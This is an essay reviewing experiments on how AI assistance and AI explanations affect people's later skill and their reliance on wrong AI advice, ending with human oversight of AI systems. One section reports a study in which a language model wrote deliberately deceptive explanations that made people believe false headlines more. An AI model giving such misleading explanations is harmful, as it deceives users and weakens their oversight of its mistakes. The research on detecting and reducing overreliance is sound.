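People can still learn a task when they see an AI's answers. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, taught 576 medical novices at a large Chinese hospital to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned people to get AI help during training, during the diagnoses that followed, during both or neither. Those who had help in training were more accurate afterwards, even without the AI. In the second, people who had AI help while making diagnoses also did better when they later worked alone.

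He and colleagues argue that AI help can work like a set of labelled examples, which show novices what to look for and what it means. Their account suggests that copying is most damaging when the answer reveals little about how to reach it. People told only that one meal has more fat do not learn that the avocado is responsible. A scan labelled as probably cancerous can teach people something about how cancer looks, especially if the AI also highlights the relevant area.

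The building-style experiment by Spitzer and colleagues supports this account, since people who saw only the AI's correct answers improved by 13.8 points. The bee experiment fits less well, because its participants also saw labelled pictures from a few recurring categories but did not improve. The bee model sometimes gave the wrong species, and the researchers deliberately chose half the photographs to be difficult for it, so its labels were less useful as examples.

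## Practice with chat assistants and later performance without them

People who practise with a chat assistant can ask it for solutions, explanations or both. If they later do worse without it, they may have copied solutions, so their worse performance is not by itself evidence that explanations do harm.

Some trials found that people did worse after practising with an assistant, and others found that they did better.

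### Open and guided chatbots in maths lessons

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two chatbots with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took a closed-book exam. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

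The researchers assigned each class to practise in one of three ways:

- with the textbook and course notes only
- with an open chatbot, which was OpenAI's GPT-4 in an interface like ChatGPT's
- with a guided tutor, which was the same model with instructions to give hints and never the full solution

The guided tutor's instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

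The scores in the table come from the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Each chatbot group's score is the textbook group's average plus the chatbot's estimated effect.

| Practice condition | Practice score | Exam score, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

In practice, students using the open chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those using the guided tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, students who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, a difference of 5.4 percentage points or about 0.2 standard deviations.

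Students who had used the guided tutor did about as well on the exam as the textbook group. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. Although the tutor students' practice scores had more than doubled, they seem to have learned no more than the textbook group. They still believed they had done better on the exam.

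Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the open chatbot as a "crutch", partly because they mostly asked it for the answer. The researchers also checked whether the chatbot had hurt students by teaching them wrong methods. When they asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. If its mistakes had misled students, they should have lost the most marks on exam problems that matched the ones it reasoned about badly, but the researchers found no significant sign of this.

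The evidence favours copying as the main cause but is not conclusive. According to the researchers' model, students would have lost about 3.5 points even on problems that the chatbot always got right. That is roughly two thirds of the total loss, but the estimate has a standard error of 2.7 points, so it is not significantly different from zero.

The guided tutor doesn't settle the question either. Unlike the open chatbot, it withheld solutions and had correct information to work from, and either difference could have prevented the loss.

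### Fractions, reading and giving up

People can do worse after using an assistant even when its answers are correct. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online trials in which OpenAI's GPT-5 helped people with fraction problems or reading questions. In the first fraction trial, the researchers gave the assistant the solution to every problem in advance, so anyone could get it by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes, they removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had to try three more problems without help.

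The researchers recruited 1,222 people and analysed data from 1,058.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI | Skipped alone, after AI | Skipped alone, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had practised with AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three trials. In the fraction trials, anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution, so the group without AI learned almost unaided.

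The loss measured in the first trial is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 people with it. The second trial instead screened people with a test taken before practice, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (p = 0.019).

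Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that people had become less persistent. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so people had nothing to lose by trying. The researchers suggest that people who get answers in seconds begin to find ordinary effort slow and unpleasant. These people may also lose the chance to learn what they can do alone.

The evidence on whether people skip more problems after using AI is mixed. People who had used AI skipped significantly more problems in the first fraction trial and the reading trial, but not in the larger and better-designed second fraction trial (p = 0.24). The reading trial also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

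A person who gives up on a problem may still know how to solve it. In the second fraction trial, people who had used AI correctly solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83% for those who had not. The gap is four points instead of six, so some of what looks like lost skill may be less willingness to try. But people also skip problems they can't do, and the trial can't separate lost skill from lost willingness. Paying people for each correct answer on the final problems would help, because those who had only lost interest would have a reason to keep going.

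Losing the assistant may also have annoyed people. In the second fraction trial, Liu and colleagues gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and then removed it, so that both groups saw the screen change. This was sensible, but losing three examples they had already read is much less frustrating than losing an assistant that does the work.

### Developers learning a new code library

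In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 software developers who regularly used Python. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower (p = 0.010), about 15% of the available points. Shen and Tamkin call the gap 17%, and a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%. The published figures don't quite agree, but the 17% is clearly a gap in percentage points. In relative terms, the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The 17% drop in the Turkish trial is relative and amounts to only 5.4 percentage points, so the two results are much less alike than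 they look.

With 26 people in each group, the size of the loss is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which may have taught them more. The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions, which fits this explanation, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question. The group without AI scored higher on the quiz even though four of its members ran out of time on the second task.

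In pilot studies for this trial, a quarter to a third of the people recruited from one site and assigned to work without AI used it anyway, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin changed sites and checked screen recordings. The same problem could affect other online experiments. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside help, but secret use could still have distorted their comparison in either direction.

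These trials tested people within minutes. Fan summarises a trial in which Barcaui found a longer-lasting loss among 120 undergraduates. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way.

### Trials that found gains or mixed results

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in their experiment with 211 undergraduates, who studied blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and wrote an essay. Students without AI could still use search engines and Wikipedia. On the first test, which students took alone, the group without AI answered 56.3% of questions correctly, and the group allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher (p = 0.021). A week later the difference was 3.9 points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

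The first result calls for some caution because more students in the AI group broke the rules during that test. Excluding everyone who admitted doing so reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so the smaller, borderline gain on that test is more trustworthy. Students who had used AI in the first session also received somewhat higher marks on the essays they wrote alone in the second (0.24 standard deviations, p = 0.083).

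The task may explain why these students gained when others lost. With AI, they spent less of their study time writing and more of it reading and searching, and the test covered facts and concepts that an assistant can explain. Solving the fraction problems was the practice, so people who handed them to an assistant lost it. Nobody has tested this explanation by randomly assigning people to different kinds of task.

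Gains are not unusual. Contractor and Reyes combined the results of 14 other experiments, including the Turkish trial, in which people took a test alone after learning with AI, and found that AI raised scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), university teachers designed AI tools for their own courses, and their students' scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations on exams that were typically supervised and written by hand. The interval was wide, from 0.06 to 0.59. Averages like these mix open chatbots with tools built for teaching, so they do not show that an open chatbot is safe for every learner.

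*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a mixed result from logic puzzles, based on data from 124 people. Participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. One group had no AI. The other two could give up points to learn where one randomly chosen object belonged, with one group giving up more points than the other.

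| Help available in the middle stage | Average time per puzzle, alone at the end | Improvement from start to end, in correct placements per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 seconds | 1.95 |
| Expensive | 87 seconds | 1.66 |
| Cheap | 112 seconds | 1.32 |

All three groups were about equally accurate at the end (p = 0.91), but people who had practiced with cheap help were significantly slower than those who had practiced with none. The difference in improvement between these two groups is much less certain, with a one-sided p-value just under 0.10. The price only modestly affected how often people asked for help, which limits what the comparison can show.

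The simulated AI gave part of the answer but no explanation. Any harm in this experiment would therefore come from receiving answers, and the experiment provides no evidence about the effects of explanations.

### Who asked for hints and who asked for solutions

In three of these studies, the researchers also looked at how people used the assistant. People who asked for explanations or hints tended to do at least as well later as those who had practiced without AI, while people who asked for solutions tended to do worse.

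| Study | Asked mainly for explanations or hints | Relied on AI for solutions | Had no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second fraction trial | 76% correct (82 people) | 65% correct (189 people) | 77% correct |
| Shen and Tamkin | 65% to 86% on the quiz (12 people) | 24% to 39% on the quiz (12 people) | About 65% to 67% |
| Contractor and Reyes, one week later | 0.24 standard deviations above the group without AI | 0.24 standard deviations below it | Baseline |

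The developers' use of the AI fell into six patterns. Two developers who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%, while four who had it write the code and asked nothing further averaged 39%. The lowest scores, averaging 24%, came from four who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their work.

This pattern makes it less likely that explanations caused the losses. If they had, the people who asked for explanations should have lost the most. But some groups are tiny. Only about six of Contractor and Reyes' students used AI purely to do the work, and their later loss was not significant (p = 0.54). The students who mixed the two approaches did best on the first test, with a gain of 0.58 standard deviations, so having AI write part of the essay did not stop them from learning.

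Shen and Tamkin grouped people by behaviour, then used quiz scores to decide which patterns counted as good for learning. Sorting any six small groups by score would produce a gap between the top and bottom halves, though probably a smaller one than the one they found. Asking for an explanation also didn't by itself distinguish the successful developers, since 21 of the 25 developers with available recordings did so at least once.

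### Why the pattern is weak evidence

People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations or hints may simply have been more motivated or more able.

In the second fraction trial, for example, 37 people who had access to the assistant reported never using it, and the chat logs mostly confirmed this. They practiced much as the people without AI did, yet they got 89% of the final problems right, compared with 77% for the group without AI, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. Access to an assistant they didn't use is unlikely to have raised their scores, so these people probably differed from the others in some way that also helped them on the test.

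Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups on the first three problems. This rules out a large initial difference in skill at easy fractions, but not differences in patience or effort, which may matter only after 15 minutes of harder problems. The researchers also asked people after the final test how they had used the assistant, when a poor result might have influenced their answers. They acknowledge that the comparison does not establish cause and effect.

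The logic-puzzle study has a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues found that people who spent a larger share of their time working before asking for help improved more, but patient people may both wait longer before asking and learn faster, whether or not waiting helps them. The 95% interval for this association also barely excludes zero, and the number of times people asked for help had no relationship to how much they improved.

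### Randomised comparisons that would settle it

Researchers can't easily control what people think about while using an assistant, but they can randomly assign what it provides. Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that steered some learners towards better ways of using the same AI tool. Steering raised later scores in four of them:

- The Turkish guided tutor raised exam scores by 0.18 standard deviations compared with the open chatbot.
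- Written guidance on using AI raised scores by 0.22.
- A requirement to take notes raised them by 0.13 to 0.14.
- A structured sequence of prompts raised them by 0.78.

In the other two studies, steering made no clear difference. In one, students learned about as much with a tutor that supported them step by step as with ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores did not rise. This is consistent with pasting questions being partly a sign of a weaker or less interested student, and not only a cause of poor learning.

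These experiments are much better evidence than comparisons between people who chose different kinds of help. They suggest that design matters, but they compare one way of using AI with another. The guided tutor beat the open chatbot but only matched the textbook. Most of the experiments, including the one with the guided tutor, also changed several things at once, so they don't isolate the effect of an explanation.

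Trials that supply fixed explanations, with no chatbot to solve the problems, test the effect of explanations more directly. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a trial in which 274 people practised maths with worked solutions written by ChatGPT, with help written by human tutors, or with no help. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% without help, and the difference between ChatGPT's help and the tutors' was not significant. The Decoder's *From AI to A+* describes a trial with nearly 1,200 people in which GPT-4's help with maths also had a positive effect. Contractor and Reyes point out that the people in that trial read explanations prepared in advance and never used the chatbot. Both results are evidence against the idea that explanations from language models generally do harm, at least in maths.

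But worked solutions contain both the answer and the reasoning, so a decisive experiment would have to separate their effects. Everyone would get the same problems and the same amount of time, and would see the correct answer after each attempt. Only what the assistant provided before the attempt would differ.

| Help before the attempt | What a lower score than unaided learning would show |
|---|---|
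| None | This group is unaided learning |
| An explanation of the method, without the answer | The explanation was harmful |
| The answer, without an explanation | Getting the answer early did harm |
| The answer and an explanation | The combination did harm, and the other two groups would help to show why |

If only the groups that got the answer early did worse, copying would be the likely cause. If the explanation helped alone but not alongside the answer, people given both probably skipped the explanation, as people seem to have done in the nutrition experiments. Another group could get a hint, such as the first step, to test whether a small part of the solution works better than a full explanation of the method.

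Even this design would not show whether choosing to ask for an explanation matters. Researchers could test that by pairing people, so that one uses the assistant freely and the other receives the same messages at the same points without asking. If both learned equally well, the content of the help would matter more than the act of asking. If the person who asked did better, the benefit might come from working out what to ask, or from getting help when it was needed.

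The studies of everyday AI use that Fan proposes would also assign the kind of help at random, and they would have to be large. A simple experiment needs nearly 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, like the one between the two Turkish chatbots. Assigning whole classes would require more people, because students in the same class tend to have similar scores.

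## How explanations that hinder learning relate to explanations that mislead

An explanation can leave a person less skilled at a task, or it can persuade them of something false about a particular case. People often call both harm, but either can happen without the other.

Suppose a navigation app recommends a detour and gives the false explanation that the bridge ahead is closed. The driver loses ten minutes but can drive and read a map as well as before. The Island Game's explanations of three-move wins, by contrast, were true and came with the winning move, but people who studied them did worse on later positions, if the reported result is right.

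| | Later skill does not suffer | Later skill suffers |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not mislead about the case at hand** | Facts about nutrition, shown without a recommendation, helped people choose meals and answer later questions | Correct explanations of three-move wins reportedly made people play worse afterwards |
| **Misleads about the case at hand** | A false report of a closed bridge sends a driver on a detour | Coloured bars led players in the lending game to give competitiveness too much weight, both with the AI and after losing it |

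The bridge example is invented, and the other three come from experiments. An explanation can mislead without being false. The bars in the lending game were meant to describe the AI's predictions faithfully, but players drew the wrong conclusion from them.

The two harms need different tests. Researchers test whether an explanation hinders learning by taking the AI away and comparing people's scores with those of unaided learners. When testing whether it misleads, they keep the AI, include some wrong recommendations, and compare people who see the AI's reasons with people who see only its recommendations. Accepting a wrong recommendation is called overreliance, and researchers usually report it as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. An explanation misleads people, on average, if it raises that share.

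### Agreeing more often with an AI

People tend to agree with an AI more often when it gives reasons. This is good if the AI is right and bad if it is wrong, so the effect on a yes-or-no decision depends on three quantities:

accuracy = q × A + (1 − q) × (1 − W)

Here q is the share of recommendations that are right, A is the share of right recommendations that people accept, and W is the share of wrong ones they accept. Suppose q is 80% and an explanation raises W from 40% to 50%. This lowers accuracy by 2 points, but a 2.5-point rise in A would offset the loss. A rise in overall agreement therefore does not show whether decisions got better or worse.

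The danger is clearest when people know something that the AI does not. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people play hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the AI had ratings of each candidate's education and experience. For the last 20, participants also had a rating of how well the candidate's personality fitted the job. This rating mattered most in determining the right answer, and the researchers told participants that the AI did not have it.

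People made a decision about each candidate, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their decision. One group saw no reasoning, another saw a brief line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that all reached the same conclusion.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, extra information | Accuracy gained from the extra information, in points |
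|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 |

Everyone became more accurate with the extra information, but people who saw reasoning improved significantly less. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. Shortening the reasoning did not help.

The loss is real but small. In the last 20 decisions, people who saw reasoning agreed with the AI about four points more often, which is less than one extra decision each. They had also been slightly more accurate than the others in the first 20, so they had less to gain, and their later decisions were worse by less than the two or three points in the table. Chen and colleagues never told participants which decisions were correct, because they did not want learning to differ between the groups, so the experiment provides evidence about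 misleading people but almost none about skill.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tendency to follow the AI in a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 entries on global health. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. On criteria that called for personal judgement, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often when it came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on factual criteria. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

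It is less clear whether the rationales led to worse decisions, because the team's conclusion has changed. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, the version in the 2025 conference proceedings, reports that people given AI recommendations, with or without rationales, did better than people working alone, and that the rationales brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions, and screeners who saw rationales were more likely to follow wrong advice to reject an entry.

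The benchmark for these decisions was the judgement of four experts, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Experts can disagree about which early ideas deserve a chance, so some of the "wrong" rejections may have been defensible. Okoone also reports that people agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time overall, with or without a rationale. If so, the rationales mainly changed which recommendations people followed.

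Making explanations more persuasive does not seem to change people's accuracy much. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment in which narrative explanations made people rely somewhat more on an AI's predictions. Their accuracy was about the same as with the predictions alone, however persuasive the narrative was.

### Plausible reasons for wrong answers

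Those explanations were ordinary attempts to justify a recommendation. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations written to deceive. In the study, 1,192 people rated how true 20 statements were, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). The statements were news headlines for some people and trivia for others. After each rating, an AI labeled the statement true or false, and people could revise their answer. About half of the labels were wrong. One group saw only the label, while another also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model.

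Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, wrong verdicts alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by a further 0.72. In both cases, the reason increased the effect by more than 40%. This is good evidence that a false answer with a false explanation can mislead people more than a false answer alone.

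The paper's title makes a different claim, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones do. Danry and colleagues base this on an unplanned analysis of how far people changed their ratings. But if someone correctly rates a true headline a 4, an honest explanation can raise that rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three. If people start out even slightly right, deceptive explanations have more room to change their ratings, so they may seem more persuasive than they are.

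One of the published trivia examples also has its labels reversed. "The black box in a plane is black" is labeled true, and the explanation that the box is bright orange is labeled deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone who trusted the "honest" explanation would have learned something false. The mistake remained even though the researchers had each checked the explanations independently, but it does not affect the main results, which concern headlines.

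*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people solved visual puzzles with help from an AI. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight possible answers. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. People who saw its answer with a written explanation corrected 16.2% of its mistakes. People who instead saw the probability it gave to each option corrected 37.5%.

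With 20 people in each group and four mistakes per person, those percentages are 13 corrections out of 80 and 30 out of 80. The difference across the four kinds of AI help was not quite significant (p = 0.055). Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers with written explanations, and a specialised puzzle-solving network supplied those with probabilities, so one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

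When the AI was wrong, people who rejected its answer still had to find the right one among the other seven. Those who worked without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles. Some people in the explanation group may have rejected the AI's answer and chosen another wrong one, which would be a failure to solve the puzzle rather than overreliance.

Cohen and colleagues have become more cautious. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), they first titled their paper "The Persuasion Paradox" and blamed fluent explanations for raising confidence and reliance. In August 2026 they dropped that title and removed the word "persuasion" from the text.

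A smaller experiment in the same paper does separate the effect of an answer from the effect of its explanation. Twenty-seven students solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their response after the answer and again after the explanation.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
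| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made the students slightly but significantly more confident (p = 0.010) without making them more accurate, whereas the answer improved only their accuracy.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations can also reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide, not always consciously, whether checking an AI is worth the effort. An explanation should help if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

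A simplified version of this idea is that a person checks when

w × V > c,

where w is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be wrong, V is what a right answer is worth to them, and c is the cost of checking in time and effort. The formula assumes that a check always finds the mistake and leads to the right answer.

Suppose someone thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and a right answer is worth 50 cents. Checking the AI's answer is then worth up to 10 cents of effort. If doing the task alone takes 30 cents of effort and checking the explanation takes 5, the person will check only if there is an explanation. If doing the task alone takes 4 cents of effort, the person will check anyway, so an explanation makes little difference. An explanation that takes 20 cents of effort to read also makes little difference, because the person will skip it.

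Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it recommended, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the recommendation was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, and people also chose the right exit more often on them. It did not reduce overreliance on small mazes of 10 by 10 squares or, contrary to the researchers' expectations, on medium-sized ones. In the later studies, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow. For example, a highlighted route takes less effort to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right, up". People also relied less on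 wrong recommendations when a correct answer earned them more money.

Other experiments support the part of the account about rewards, though they tested AI advice in general rather than explanations. Ars Technica's *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) describes a study in which small payments and immediate feedback made people 19 points more likely to overrule a faulty AI, while a 30-second time limit made them 12 points less likely.

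In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using hard questions that the AI always got wrong. People who had access to its advice almost stopped answering "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made them more careful, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people who had no AI.

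The maze task is unusually favourable to explanations, because anyone who follows a wrong route on the screen will see it cross a wall. A false reason for believing a headline can look sound unless the reader looks up the facts. In the hiring experiment, reading the AI's reasoning more carefully could not reveal what information about personality would have added, because the AI had none.

Danry and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. False headlines were less convincing when the AI's reason did not logically support its verdict (p = 0.02). A reader can notice a gap in an argument without looking anything up. But this was one of many comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated.

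Cohen and colleagues also found that written explanations helped with a different task. They gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six and wrong on four.

| Help given | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
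| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the AI's explanations were better at both accepting its right answers and correcting its wrong ones. They were also the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. One likely reason is that people could compare a written argument directly with the text of the question, whereas in the visual puzzles they had to translate words into shapes. But the two studies also used different models, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference mattered.

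The evidence on correcting mistakes is less certain than the evidence on accuracy. The paper gives the same test statistic for both (H = 22.30), probably because someone copied one by accident.

An explanation can make checking easier, but it can also make the AI seem less likely to be wrong. The cost-benefit account needs to include this second effect to cover explanations that mislead. In the earlier example, suppose a fluent explanation persuades the person that the AI is wrong only 5% of the time. Checking then seems worth only 2.5 cents, which is less than even a 5-cent check costs. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test this effect, because they designed their mazes to keep trust from affecting the results. An experiment could test it by asking people how likely they think the AI is to be wrong before and after they read each explanation, and recording whether they check the AI's answer.

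### How each harm could lead to the other

A person who has lost skill may find it harder to notice an AI's mistakes. If they accept those mistakes and the reasons given for them, they may learn something false and become even less skilled. For example, a trainee loan officer who studies an AI's explanations might come to distrust competitive borrowers too much. If the AI then wrongly rejected a competitive borrower, the trainee would see nothing odd and would take the rejection as further reason to distrust such borrowers.

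Researchers have tested parts of this cycle, but the evidence for some links is much better than for others.

| Link | Evidence | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations reduce skill | The Island Game and the lending game | Directly, but in very few experiments |
| AI help as a whole reduces skill | Trials of fractions, reading, school maths and coding | Directly, with losses in some trials and gains in others |
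| Less skill makes AI mistakes harder to catch | Learners who knew less about statistics lost more from a chatbot's errors | Mostly by comparing people who already differed |
| Undetected mistakes become lessons | Wrong reasons in the building-style experiment, and mistaken weights in the lending game | Partly |
| The cycle repeats and gets worse | None | Not at all |

The second link has the most experiments behind it, including those by Liu and colleagues. But the losses may come from people copying answers, so they do not show that explanations start the cycle.

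The third link seems obvious, since a person who cannot do a task will struggle to correct someone else's attempt. Fast Company Middle East quotes a researcher, Tankelevitch, who says that some office workers suspect an AI is wrong but do not know enough to correct it.

But skill does not always protect people. The experts in the MIT Solve experiment followed written rationales about as readily as everyone else. In the headline experiment, people who scored well on a test of careful thinking were no better at resisting deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues did not test their knowledge, so these people may have overestimated what they knew.

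The most relevant study followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether pairs of news headlines and images were real. Mansoor's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* reports that AI assistants helped people detect fake news while they had them. But people who relied on AI to check facts became 15% worse at detecting fake news without it, according to MIT News' *AI’s impact on cognitive ability*. Spotting a false story takes much the same skill as spotting a false verdict about one. However, the study measured the decline on news rather than on the AI's own mistakes, and the decline followed AI help in general rather than explanations in particular.

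The evidence for the fourth link is weaker than later papers suggest. In the building-style experiment, the only clear loss without the AI was in how well people described the styles, not in how accurately they classified buildings. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone. The lending game offers better support, because players kept making the same mistake after the AI was gone.

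The cycle is also avoidable. The lending-game players never learned which borrowers had repaid, so nothing corrected their mistaken belief. Someone who regularly finds out how cases end can notice that a rule does not work. Explanations can interrupt the cycle too, by making a mistake visible to a person who could not have solved the problem alone, as when someone who is bad at mazes sees that a route goes through a wall.

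One experiment could test most of the cycle. Researchers would randomly assign people to study examples with a harmful explanation or to learn unaided. Everyone would then take a test alone, supervise the same AI, which would make planted mistakes, and take another test alone. If the cycle is real, the group given the harmful explanation should catch fewer mistakes, and the gap between the groups should be wider on the second test than on the first. A third group that supervised an AI without mistakes would show whether the mistakes had widened the gap.

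### People who supervise AI systems

Both harms matter when an organisation relies on a person to catch an AI's mistakes. Many laws require such oversight, but *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports mixed evidence on how well it works. It also notes the irony that organisations often adopt an AI hoping it will make better decisions than people, then ask those same people to correct it.

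Even experts miss many of an AI system's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. They also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI.

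Rates like these cause more trouble when mistakes are rare. Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. Supervisors who perform like the *EduPanel* experts would catch 22 mistakes, miss 28 and object to 95 correct outputs. About four in five of their objections would be unjustified, and they might start to doubt themselves when they disagree with the AI.

People also have less reason to check a more accurate AI. In the earlier example, a person who thought the AI was wrong 20% of the time would spend up to 10 cents of effort on checking. If the AI improves to being wrong only 2% of the time, and the person knows this, checking is worth only 1 cent. They will then skip a 5-cent check and let every mistake through. Skipping the check may be reasonable for them but bad for others, because a supervisor does the checking while a mistake may harm a patient or job applicant.

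Organisations could pay supervisors for the mistakes they catch, give them more time, or make each check easier. A useful explanation for a supervisor would point to evidence that could prove the AI wrong, such as the sentence in a medical record that a diagnosis depends on. A longer or more fluent argument might make the supervisor more confident without helping them catch mistakes.

Organisations also need to measure the two harms separately. Planting mistakes in the AI's output would show how many its supervisors catch, and whether they catch more with explanations or without them. Giving supervisors occasional cases without the AI would show whether they can still do the work. A skilled doctor may accept a bad recommendation at the end of a long shift, and a doctor who has lost some skill may still catch mistakes that an explanation makes obvious. The second doctor would pass the test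 with planted mistakes but might struggle when the AI is unavailable or its explanation hides the mistake.
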